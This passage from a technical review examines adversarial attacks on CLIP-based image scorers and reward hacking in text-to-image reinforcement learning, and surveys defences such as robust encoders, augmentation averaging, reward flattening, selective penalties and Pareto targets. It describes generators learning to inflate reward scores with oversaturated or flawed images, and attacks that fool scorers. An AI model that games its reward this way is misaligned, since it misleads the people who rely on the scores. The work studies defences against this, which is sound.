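The robustness seems to be real at small radii. Croce and colleagues attacked their image-similarity metrics on the NIGHTS dataset. At an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, the FARE version of ConvNeXt-B had an accuracy of 74.3% after both 50 and 1,000 attack steps. At an ℓ2 radius of 3, a type of limit not used in its training, accuracy fell only from 66.7% to 65.6%. In case uninformative gradients had weakened these attacks, Croce and colleagues added 5,000 queries of Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. It did not fool the metric on any more images.

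A thousand steps of PGD is a limited test of strong optimisation, because the extra steps only search the same small region around the image more thoroughly, whereas a generator's steps can move the image outside that region.

Protection weakens as the attack radius grows. In zero-shot classification, Schlarmann and colleagues' robust models were already much less accurate at 4/255 than at 2/255. Croce and colleagues tested larger radii on NIGHTS and found that the TeCoA metric's accuracy eventually reached zero under both norms. They wanted to see this, because an attack that can change the image freely should always succeed. It isn't necessarily a flaw in the metric, because a large enough change can make the reference picture really look more like the wrong alternative, and a person would then change their answer too. It would be more useful to know whether the metric fails at a smaller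 radius than the one at which people change their answers. If it does, an optimiser could game it at radii between the two.

The image reconstructions in the same paper are better evidence that robustness helps even when optimisation can change an image a lot, since robust CLIP still produced recognisable pictures within an ℓ2 radius of 100. But the target was the embedding of a real photograph rather than text. When CLIPAG optimised images to match text, it achieved a higher CLIP score than CogView but a much worse FID.

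### One picture for ten captions

Some images get high scores for many prompts at once. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for a single image that standard CLIP would match to ten famous paintings, each described by its title and artist. They maximised the lowest of its ten scores,

max over x of min over k of cos(φ(x), ψ(t_k))

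so that the search could not settle for an excellent match with only a few of the titles.

| Image | CLIP scores with the ten titles |
|---|---|
| The painting that belongs to each title | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| One image, optimised by gradient from random pixels | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| One image, optimised with PGD from an existing picture | 0.45 to 0.49 |
| One image, found without gradients | 0.32 to 0.38 |

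To a person, such images look unrecognisable or unrelated to the titles. The PGD version worked only with larger changes than attacks usually allow, so this weakness lies mostly outside the radii that robust training covers.

Freiberger and colleagues connect it to the modality gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings. Even the right painting scores only about 0.3 with its title, which is easy to beat. Suppose the embeddings of the ten titles were all perpendicular to one another. A vector pointing midway between them would have a cosine of 1/√10, or 0.32, with each title, which is already as high as most of the real paintings. If any two titles had a cosine of 0.3 with each other, the midway vector would reach

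√((1 + 9 × 0.3) / 10) ≈ 0.61

with all ten. The optimiser only has to find an image whose embedding lies near that vector.

TeCoA, FARE and CLIPAG all freeze the text encoder, so the midway vector does not move. FARE also tries to keep the embeddings of real images unchanged, which would leave their scores near 0.3. An image close to the midway vector could therefore still outscore real images, although a robust image encoder may make such an image harder to find. Freiberger and colleagues evaluated making the model more robust and detecting these images automatically as possible defences. They also found that narrowing the modality gap made the images less effective.

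The gradient-free search is the most relevant to image generation. It searched over the compact codes that Stable Diffusion's decoder turns into pictures, using only the scores of those pictures. It ran for 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates each, or some 560,000 images, which is a lot but not impossible for a long training run. A generator fine-tuned on many prompts could in principle learn to return one such picture for all of them. This may be hard in practice, because a full diffusion model is more constrained in what it can produce than its decoder alone.

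### Written words

CLIP also gives higher scores to images that contain the words of the prompt, as Frans and colleagues saw with their yeti and Ganz and Elad with "fiesta". When someone adds text to an image to mislead a model, researchers call it a typographic attack. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) tried 579 attack texts against zero-shot classification, and notes that people can easily see the text in the pictures. Because the text doesn't need to be invisible, the change to the image doesn't need to stay within a small radius.

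*Dyslexify* (2025) traced the effect of typographic attacks to particular attention heads in the later half of CLIP's image encoder, which pass information about written text to the class token. Switching these heads off improved accuracy on pictures with misleading words by up to 22.06% and lowered it on ordinary pictures by less than 1%. But Nie and colleagues found that most of the robustness of adversarially trained CLIP came from the earliest layers, so adversarial training may leave CLIP's ability to read largely intact. The robust encoders' reconstructions also suggest this, since they kept small written words from the original photographs. There seems to be no published test of TeCoA or FARE against typographic attacks, though one would be easy to run.

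If a scorer couldn't read text at all, it couldn't check whether a shop sign says "open" when the prompt asks for that. A scorer should reward the word in that case and ignore it when the prompt asks for an open window. Limiting how much the score can change when pixel values shift by a few steps can't produce that distinction.

### Failures under reinforcement learning

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the image generator Janus-Pro on several ordinary rewards for about 3,000 steps each. Reinforcement learning needs only the reward's value for a finished image, not its gradient. This should make invisible pixel patterns harder to find, but the generator still learned to raise its reward at the expense of image quality.

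| Reward | Other scores | Typical images |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | Aesthetics rose; correct objects and match to the prompt got worse | Vivid, oversaturated and unrealistic |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | Preference, aesthetics and image quality got worse | Simple scenes centred on the named objects |
| ORM, a multimodal language model that judges the match to the prompt | Preference, aesthetics and image quality got worse | Simple scenes centred on the named objects |
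| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together | Smaller, steadier gains | Still oversaturated |

The run with HPSv2 alone failed most severely, and its scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. All four runs also produced broken structures, such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

Combining rewards helps when one of them penalises what the other encourages. For example, Grounding DINO can give a lower score when the bright colours encouraged by HPSv2 obscure an object. But if neither reward lowers its score for a third arm, their sum won't either. The combined run also continued to optimise for the colours that HPSv2 rewards.

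To check for this shared blind spot, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each pair made for the same prompt, with one image free of artifacts and the other visibly flawed. The table shows how many times each reward, including their own ArtifactReward, scored the clean image higher and how many times it scored the flawed one higher.

| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
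|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPSv2's result is close to chance: random guessing would land at least this far from an even split about a third of the time. The aesthetic predictor favours the flawed images. Both scorers are built on CLIP, and these tests involved no adversarial perturbations. Applying FARE's loss to HPSv2 would presumably preserve most of these mistakes, so robustness to invisible changes is of limited use against a generator that has learned to produce visible flaws such as extra arms.

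*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports similar trade-offs. Optimising for PickScore tended to reduce image quality, and optimising for legible text slightly harmed aesthetics, even with the paper's defence against reward hacking.

The scorer's sensitivity to small image changes probably contributes too, at least when the generator follows the reward's gradient. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* trained Stable Diffusion that way on HPSv2, and scores from held-out reward models were lower when HPSv2 was more sensitive to such changes. A robust scorer might prevent that part of the problem.

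### A reward for spotting artifacts

Hong and colleagues' remedy was to add a reward for the missing quality. ArtifactReward asks a multimodal language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and computes

score = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

from the probabilities of the two answers. The model itself needs no retraining. An automatic procedure improves the wording of the question on about 200 labelled images, by having a language model study the mistakes, propose new wordings and keep the best ones. If those images overlap with the 202 test pairs, the result in the table flatters ArtifactReward.

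On WISE, a benchmark that uses GPT-4o as the judge, the larger version of Janus-Pro (7 billion parameters) scored as follows:

| Training reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPSv2 + ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

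Using HPSv2 alone as the reward made the images prettier but less realistic, a clear case of reward hacking. Adding ArtifactReward more than reversed the loss of realism but lost some of the aesthetic gain, partly because the colours became less exaggerated. Reward hacking is less clear in the smaller Janus-Pro (1 billion parameters), where HPSv2 improved all three measures and raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45. An imperfect reward may still help a weak generator a lot, and do more harm to a better one.

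The supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reports gains on a further benchmark, where ArtifactReward raised the faithfulness score of the larger HPSv2-trained model from 0.85 to 1.07. But all the benchmark judges are multimodal language models, like ArtifactReward itself, and may share some of its preferences, so human ratings would be more convincing. ArtifactReward also gets 39 of the 202 pairs wrong, so a generator might eventually learn to draw artifacts that the reward model misses.

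### Robust reward models for text

The nearest direct test of adversarially trained rewards comes from language models. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied reward models that score a chatbot's answers. They trained some of them against a combination of four manipulations:

- simple edits, such as deleting or swapping words
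- gradient-guided swaps of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model reads
- PGD perturbations of the tokens' embeddings
- unrelated sentences inserted into the answer

For all of these except PGD, the training adds a penalty

max(0, r(x′) − r(x))²

where r(x) is the reward for the original answer and r(x′) the reward for the altered one. It therefore punishes the model only when the alteration raises the score.

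Tamber and colleagues then took the worse answers to a set of questions and edited them until they outscored the better one. Each attack could take up to 512 steps and try 256 candidates per step. For inserted sentences, they instead counted how often the insertion raised a good answer's score. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Adversarial training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentences |
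|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| PGD only | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 |
| Combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

Combined training slowed attacks more than it prevented them. Simple edits still succeeded most of the time, but needed 276 steps on average instead of 98, counting each failure as 512. Tamber and colleagues warn that smaller attack budgets can make a model look misleadingly robust, a concern that also applies to robust CLIP. PGD alone, the method closest to robust CLIP's training, helped only a little and gave no reliable protection against inserted sentences, which are perhaps the closest text equivalent of writing a word on a picture.

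The next experiment trained a chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on each kind of reward. The chatbots trained on robust rewards drifted less from the original model. A language model judged their answers better than those of the chatbot trained on the ordinary reward in about 46% of comparisons, and worse in 39% to 43%. Excluding ties, they won 52% to 54% of comparisons, a statistically significant but small advantage.

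Robustness is the most likely explanation for the improvement. Less drift doesn't seem to explain it by itself, because a stronger penalty on drift with the ordinary reward lowered the chatbot's win rate against the original model from 55.5% to 52.5%. Better ordinary accuracy doesn't explain it either, because the most strongly trained reward model predicted held-out preferences worse than the ordinary one and still produced a better chatbot. However, the ordinary reward also improved the chatbot, so this was not a case of robustness preventing severe reward hacking.

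I am more confident that the general idea applies to images than that the particular method does. Training pushes both chatbots and image generators towards weaknesses in their rewards, and a more robust reward gave somewhat better results for chatbots. But the successful reward models had also trained on visible changes, and the study didn't train a chatbot on a PGD-only reward. It therefore gives only weak support for using unmodified FARE as a reward, and better support for an image scorer that is also trained not to raise its score for pasted words, excessive colour or duplicated limbs.

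### The missing test

To test this for images, someone could fine-tune copies of the same generator, one on standard CLIP's score and others on the scores of robust versions of that CLIP model, and save images from each at regular intervals. People and scorers not derived from CLIP would then rate the images for realism and match to the prompt. A robust scorer may change the generator more slowly, so comparing the runs after equal numbers of steps could make it look better than it is. Comparing them at equal distances from the original generator would be fairer. Human ratings should reach a higher peak if robustness improves the reward, and a later but no higher one if it only delays the gaming.

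Choosing the best of n images would take less compute, but it would test the scorer only on ordinary generated images. Suppose a score is the sum of an image's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. On average, half of any gain in score from selection is then error, whatever n is. A robust scorer would do better only if it made smaller errors on these ordinary images. FARE² has only a small lead over standard CLIP at finding the image for a caption, so any such improvement would probably be modest.

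## Can a scorer be protected without adversarial training?

People can make standard CLIP harder to exploit without retraining it. They can average its score over altered copies of an image, restrict which images the optimiser can reach, or limit how far training changes the generator. Most of these methods need little extra computation, and one of them can produce recognisable pictures from standard CLIP without a generator. Except for averaging, they protect only a single optimisation run and leave the scorer unchanged, so they don't help someone who has to score images made elsewhere.

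### Averaging over altered copies

An averaged CLIP score has the form

s_avg(x, t) = mean over T of cos(φ(T(x)), ψ(t))

where each T is a random alteration, such as a crop, a shift or a change of colour. *VQGAN-CLIP* (2022), the paper on the VQGAN+CLIP program, explains this as a way to steady the optimiser. The gradient from a single image is noisy, but the main content of a picture survives most crops and flips, so the average varies less from step to step.

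Averaging also weakens adversarial patterns. In the earlier example of a linear scorer, a perturbation of 4/255 per value could raise the score by 2.36. Suppose neighbouring weights in that scorer are unrelated. Averaging over N shifted copies then replaces each weight with the mean of N unrelated weights, which is about √N times smaller. The possible gain falls to about 0.42 with 32 shifts, and to about 0.02 with all 113 × 113 shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction. The same averaging hardly changes a broad patch of similar weights, so the optimiser can raise the score more with large shapes than with fine noise.

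This fits CLIPDraw, where augmentation helped standard CLIP more than adversarial training did. Augmentation doesn't remove the problem completely, since Croce and colleagues still saw more fine noise with standard CLIP than with robust CLIP when both used 32 altered views. Written words also stay readable after shifts and many crops, so averaging offers little protection against them.

Some recent defences protect CLIP's classifications by using altered copies of the input image. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) combines the original image with copies that have random geometric changes, colour changes, blur or noise. *AGC* (2026) argues that stronger alterations work better because they tend to move an attacked image's embedding towards the correct class. A generator trained on a score averaged over such copies would be a harder test, because it would optimise against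 the alterations.

### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing uses Gaussian noise as the alteration. For a classifier, it comes with a mathematical guarantee against perturbations up to a certain size.

The guarantee is much less useful for a CLIP score. A cosine has a range of 2, so with noise of standard deviation 0.2, Shen and colleagues' limit on the slope of the smoothed function is about 8. Over an ℓ2 distance of 1.5, CLIPAG's training radius, that limit allows a change of 12, six times the score's range. Guaranteeing a change of at most 0.05 would require a standard deviation of about 48, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

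The real change is probably far smaller than this worst case, so smoothing may still help in practice. But a classifier only has to keep the same top class, while a scorer has to rank decent images whose scores may differ by 0.01. Noise heavy enough to hide an adversarial pattern may also hide the details that separate two such images.

### Searching a generator's codes

VQGAN+CLIP adjusts the compact code that a generator turns into an image, rather than the pixels. If the code has 1,000 numbers, small changes to it can move the image in at most 1,000 independent directions, out of 150,528 in pixel space. An adversarial direction unrelated to those would keep only √(1,000/150,528), or about 8%, of its length when projected onto them. The optimiser therefore gains less from moving a given distance, but nothing limits the total distance it can move.

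Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *FuseDream*, showed that this restriction can fail. They started from a BigGAN code that produced a dog and optimised it for "A photo of a cat". The CLIP score rose, but the picture remained a dog with slightly different colours. When they instead averaged the score over copies of the picture with random changes of colour, position and size, and with parts cut out, the dog soon became a white cat. This second run raised the ordinary CLIP score about as much as the first, but the first did not raise the averaged score in the same way.

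Their full method also improves the search. It tries 10,000 random codes, keeps the best few, and optimises a weighted mixture of them for 1,000 steps, which takes about three minutes per image on one consumer graphics card. They tested it on 30,000 MS-COCO captions. In the table, retrieval is the percentage of images that either CLIP or an older, unrelated model matched to the right caption among 100.

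| Images | Retrieval, CLIP | Retrieval, older model | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8 | 68.6 | 6.1 |
| BigSleep | 91.9 | 28.8 | 66.5 |
| FuseDream, mixture of ten codes | 98.5 | 66.1 | 21.9 |

BigSleep is an earlier program that also searches BigGAN's codes. CLIP scores its images above real photographs for how well they match their captions, but the older model scores them far below photographs. FuseDream's images score almost as high as photographs on the older model, which is good evidence that they show what the captions describe. CLIP still scores them far above photographs, so its scores are probably still somewhat inflated. Because Liu and colleagues changed the search as well as the score, the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from averaging.

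### Drawing at several resolutions at once

The strongest challenge to the idea that recognisable gradients require robust training comes from Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*. They drew volcanoes, city skylines and national flags with standard CLIP alone, by optimising an image as a sum of layers:

I = ½ + ½·tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r))

Each P_r is a colour image of r × r pixels, with r ranging from 1 to 224. The program enlarges each image to 224 × 224 before adding it to the others, and the tanh keeps the pixel values in the valid range. The optimiser updates all the images together.

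This helps because plain gradient steps build broad shapes much faster than static. In the 7 × 7 layer, for example, each cell covers 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels of the final image, and its gradient is the sum of those pixels' gradients. If brightening any of the pixels would raise the score equally, the sum is 1,024 times one pixel's gradient. If the pixel gradients have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the sum is only about 32 times one pixel's gradient.

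The finest layer can still hold any pattern, including an adversarial one, so the layers change what the optimiser finds first but don't exclude the images that fool CLIP. This may be one reason the method works with only 100 steps. A much longer run would show whether static returns.

Fort and Whitaker also rely on augmentation. At every step they score 32 copies of the image with random shifts of up to 56 pixels and added noise, and they average the gradients of three CLIP models. They report that one model is enough, although some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. Their ablation consists of three pictures: optimising pixels directly gave an adversarial pattern, augmentation with several models gave some structure, and adding the layers gave a coherent image. They say that neither the layers nor the augmentation is enough on its own.

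The text of the prompt appeared in these images too. Fort and Whitaker suppressed it by adding the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to the objective with a weight of −0.3 or −0.6, which lowered the score of images that resembled text. They also gave the phrase "multiple exposure" a negative weight to discourage overlapping pictures. Negative phrases are a simple remedy for known shortcuts, but penalizing text would be a poor choice for a prompt that asks for a shop sign.

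The evidence is a set of example pictures, with no FID, human ratings or held-out scorers. Fort and Whitaker also note that the power spectrum of a generated image falls off with frequency, as it does in natural photographs. This is weak support, because an image made by summing coarse and fine layers would tend to have such a spectrum whatever it depicted.

Even so, the pictures suggest that standard CLIP's gradients contain much of the same information as a robust model's, mixed with patterns that the optimiser has to avoid. Adversarial training is therefore not necessary for drawing recognisable images, though it may still give better ones. Running the layered method with standard and robust CLIP under the same settings would test that. The layers offer no protection for scoring finished images or for training a generator that doesn't build its pictures in layers.

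### Flattening the reward

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, by Kwanyoung Kim and Byeongsu Sim, aims at the case in which a generator learns from a reward's gradient. It replaces the reward r(x) with its lowest value near the image:

r_flat(x) = min_{‖δ‖ < ρ} r(x + δ) ≈ r(x − ρ∇r/‖∇r‖)

For a small ρ this is about r(x) − ρ‖∇r(x)‖, the reward minus a penalty for its steepness. An image whose high score would vanish after a tiny change therefore earns less than one whose score is stable. Kim and Sim apply the same idea to the generator's weights, which gives a training step with four parts:

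1. Generate an image for a prompt.
2. Find the direction in pixel space that lowers the reward fastest, and record a shift of length ρ in that direction.
3. Do the same for the generator's weights, with a shift of length ρ_w.
4. Generate the image again with the shifted weights, add the recorded pixel shift, and use the resulting gradient to update the original weights.

The reward model stays fixed. The second generation and the extra gradients probably about double the work per step.

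The motivation comes from one run, in which Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and measured sharpness, meaning how much the reward dropped under such a shift. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward, neither of which was used in training. But the measurements come from successive stages of the same run, and any two quantities that drift during training will be correlated. The result is therefore consistent with sharpness causing reward hacking, but doesn't establish it.

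The main test adds flattening to four existing methods, which differ mainly in how the reward's gradient passes back through the denoising steps. All of them train on HPSv2. These are the scores on the HPD prompts, HPSv2's own test set, before and after adding flattening:

| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 → 28.28 (+1.41) | 20.67 → 20.91 (+0.24) | 0.126 → 0.191 (+0.065) |
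| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 (+7.09) | 20.21 → 21.53 (+1.32) | 0.032 → 0.528 (+0.496) |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 (+0.86) | 21.96 → 22.13 (+0.17) | 0.794 → 0.903 (+0.109) |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 (+0.64) | 21.91 → 21.92 (+0.01) | 0.842 → 1.452 (+0.610) |

The differences here are calculated from the raw scores because several of the printed gains are wrong. DRTune's ImageReward of 1.452 is also doubtful, since the paper's text and supplement give 0.903, which would make the gain 0.061. The supplement also lists slightly different starting scores for AlignProp, which would make its gains 6.90 and 1.18.

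AlignProp is the only clear case of reward hacking on these prompts. Ordinary training lowered its PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21, and flattening more than reversed the loss. By PickScore's formula, a gap of 1.32 means a user would prefer the higher-scoring image about 79% of the time, compared with only 54% for ReFL's gap of 0.17.

Flattening also raised the training reward in every row. If it only stopped the generator from exploiting HPSv2, one would expect the training reward to rise less and the held-out scores to rise more. Without flattening, AlignProp barely improved even the HPSv2.1 score, so flattening may have fixed an unstable training run. Better optimisation and less exploitation of the scorer could both explain the results in the table.

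Because PickScore and HPSv2 both descend from CLIP, ImageReward is the more independent check. It also improved throughout, though mostly by modest amounts.

The gains are smaller on newer generators. For Stable Diffusion 3 with ReFL, flattening raised HPSv2.1 by 0.21, although the printed gain is 1.45, which repeats the SDXL figure. PickScore rose from 22.37 to 22.41, but the generator had scored 22.40 before any fine-tuning. On the larger Flux model with ReFL, flattening raised HPSv2.1 by 0.16 and PickScore by 0.07.

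In their supplement, Kim and Sim also test the two shifts separately. With AlignProp, either one alone gave most of the improvement. With DRTune, either one alone lowered PickScore from 21.91 to 21.83, so the claim that each part consistently helps is too strong. The radius also matters. On Stable Diffusion 3 with DRTune, an image radius of 0.1 gave a PickScore of 22.25, below the 22.33 without flattening. Kim and Sim chose 0.01 using the same HPD test prompts they report results on, which may make the method look slightly better than it is.

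If 0.01 is the Euclidean length of the whole shift, as the formula implies, the shift is 150 times shorter than the perturbations in CLIPAG's training. Flattening would then penalise steepness only very close to each input and would be a much weaker constraint than a robust encoder.

In the human study, 17 annotators compared images from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. They preferred the looks of the flattened version in 57% to 65% of comparisons and its match to the prompt in 57% to 68%, depending on the generator and the training method. Kim and Sim acknowledge that the study is too small for firm conclusions, but it is still more informative than another CLIP-based score.

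### Is a robust reward model impractical?

FARE adversarially fine-tunes CLIP without labels and with little compute. Kim and Sim overlook it when they claim that an equally robust reward model would be impractical. *AGC* objects that adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP typically needs labels and substantial computation, but FARE is an exception.

FARE has to run only once per scorer, while flattening adds work each time someone fine-tunes a generator. Kim and Sim's other argument, that robustness needs a very expressive model, is stronger. Robust CLIP loses accuracy on fine distinctions, and people's preferences between two images may depend on them.

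It is uncertain whether enough resistance would remain to protect a preference model, because small changes in cosine can change its predictions substantially. PickScore multiplies its cosine by about 100, so a difference of 0.01 corresponds to a 73% preference. When Ganz and Elad attacked CLIP-JEM, its average scores changed by 0.005 to 0.007. With PickScore's scaling, the same change would shift a preference model's score by 0.5 to 0.7 points, enough to turn an even choice into a predicted preference of 62% to 67%. A generator can therefore still exploit a preference model built on an encoder that is robust by the usual tests.

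Another open question is whether to apply FARE's loss to a finished preference model or to train an already robust encoder on human choices, which might reduce its robustness. Robust CLIP stayed robust after Croce and colleagues trained it on similarity judgments, which is encouraging, but those judgments concern pairs of images, not prompts.

### Penalising only the suspicious images

Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting from the original generator. In the ideal solution, the probability of an image x is proportional to

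p_original(x) · e^{r(x)/β}

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the reward overrates an image by 0.1 and β is 0.04, training makes that image e^2.5, or about 12, times too likely. A larger β reduces the error, but it also holds back real improvements.

*GARDO* applies the penalty only where the reward looks untrustworthy. For each image, it calculates the fraction of the batch that the image outscores on the training reward, then subtracts the average of that fraction under two other scorers, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. An image that outscores 95% of the batch on the reward but only 20% and 30% on the others gets a suspicion score of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. Only the most suspicious images, about 10% of the batch, receive the penalty. The method also periodically resets the reference generator to a recent copy, so that the penalty doesn't tie training to an outdated model.

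To preserve variety, the method also changes how it treats images that earn an above-average reward. It multiplies each one's advantage by the image's distance from the most similar image in the group, which favours good images that differ from the rest. Finally, the method no longer divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, because that division can turn meaningless differences between similar images into strong training signals.

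The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write legible text, with these results:

| Training | Legible text | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty, 600 steps | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Penalty on every image, 600 steps | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO, 600 steps | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GARDO, 1,400 steps | 0.96 | 22.31 | 9.51 | 21.03 |

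After 600 steps, the selective penalty kept nearly all the gain in legible text without lowering PickScore or HPSv3, though diversity fell slightly. After 1,400 steps, PickScore, HPSv3 and diversity were all below the original generator's, so the method may delay reward hacking more than it prevents it. In a second task, which rewarded correct objects, counts and positions, HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 6.73 without a penalty and to 9.27 with GARDO. Penalising every image raised HPSv3 to 10.17, but the training reward was much lower.

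The paper also reports ImageReward and aesthetic scores as unseen measures, although both help to choose which images to penalise. PickScore and HPSv3 are fairer checks. The choice of helper models matters because the penalty can only catch errors that they don't share with the reward. The aesthetic predictor favoured the visibly flawed images in Hong and colleagues' test, so it would be poor at detecting extra limbs.

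### Aiming for scores the generator can already reach

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP's score alone. After 400 steps the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, while the scores from two preference scorers, HPS and HP, had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%.

They blame such failures partly on using one target for all prompts, even though some prompts allow much higher scores than others. This explanation is not fully convincing, because the loss they criticise is a constant minus the weighted rewards, and the constant doesn't affect the gradient. The more likely problem is that this loss keeps falling as the score rises, however high the score already is.

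The method gives training a stopping point. Before training, the generator makes 50 images for each prompt, and several reward models score them. The method keeps an image unless another scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The remaining images form the "Pareto front" for that prompt. Training then moves weaker images towards the front using optimal transport, which pairs them with targets so that the total squared distance between their scores is small. At this stage the targets are scores that ordinary samples have already reached, so training puts less pressure on the generator to produce strange images with even higher scores.

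GPT-4o meanwhile checks sample images for early signs of collapse. When it finds them, the program removes the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test images. The last stage keeps only the two rewards that best predict human choices and takes its targets from the generator's own newer images. This lets the scores rise beyond the first front but weakens the protection.

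Ba and colleagues count how often an image improves on every reward at once, which makes it harder to miss losses on other rewards when one score is inflated. With their method, 48.0% of images improved on both of the two strongest rewards, compared with 36.2% for the best alternative. Across all four rewards, which include CLIP and HPS, 17.1% of images improved on all four and 2.4% got worse on all four. The method adds only about two hours of preparation (12% of the training time) and 3% more time per step.

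Ten annotators preferred the results to the original generator's in 76.3% of comparisons, and to results from training on HP alone in 61.3%. A good single reward therefore seems to provide much of the benefit. The study used 300 prompts, but every reported percentage matches a whole number of wins out of 93, so each may be based on fewer than 300 judgments.

### How the methods compare

The last row gives adversarial fine-tuning with FARE for comparison.

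| Approach | What it hinders | Extra cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over altered copies | Patterns that depend on exact pixel positions | One pass per copy, often 32 | Scores from other models, example pictures |
| Averaging over noise | Very fine patterns | One pass per noisy copy, some loss of detail | A guarantee for classifiers that is too weak for CLIP scores |
| Searching a generator's codes | Images the generator cannot make | A search for every image | Fails without augmentation in the dog-to-cat example |
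| Several resolutions at once | Static that appears early in optimisation | Seconds per image | Example pictures only |
| Flattened reward | Scores that vanish after a tiny change | Probably about double the work per training step | Automatic scores, 17 annotators |
| Selective penalty | Images that the reward rates far above other scorers | Two more scorers | Automatic scores, with slow decline in longer training |
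| Targets for each prompt | The pull towards ever higher scores | 12% preparation, 3% per step | Automatic scores, ten annotators |
| FARE | Small changes to any image, within a radius | About 0.2% of CLIP's training, once | Strong attack tests, but apparently none as a reward for generators |
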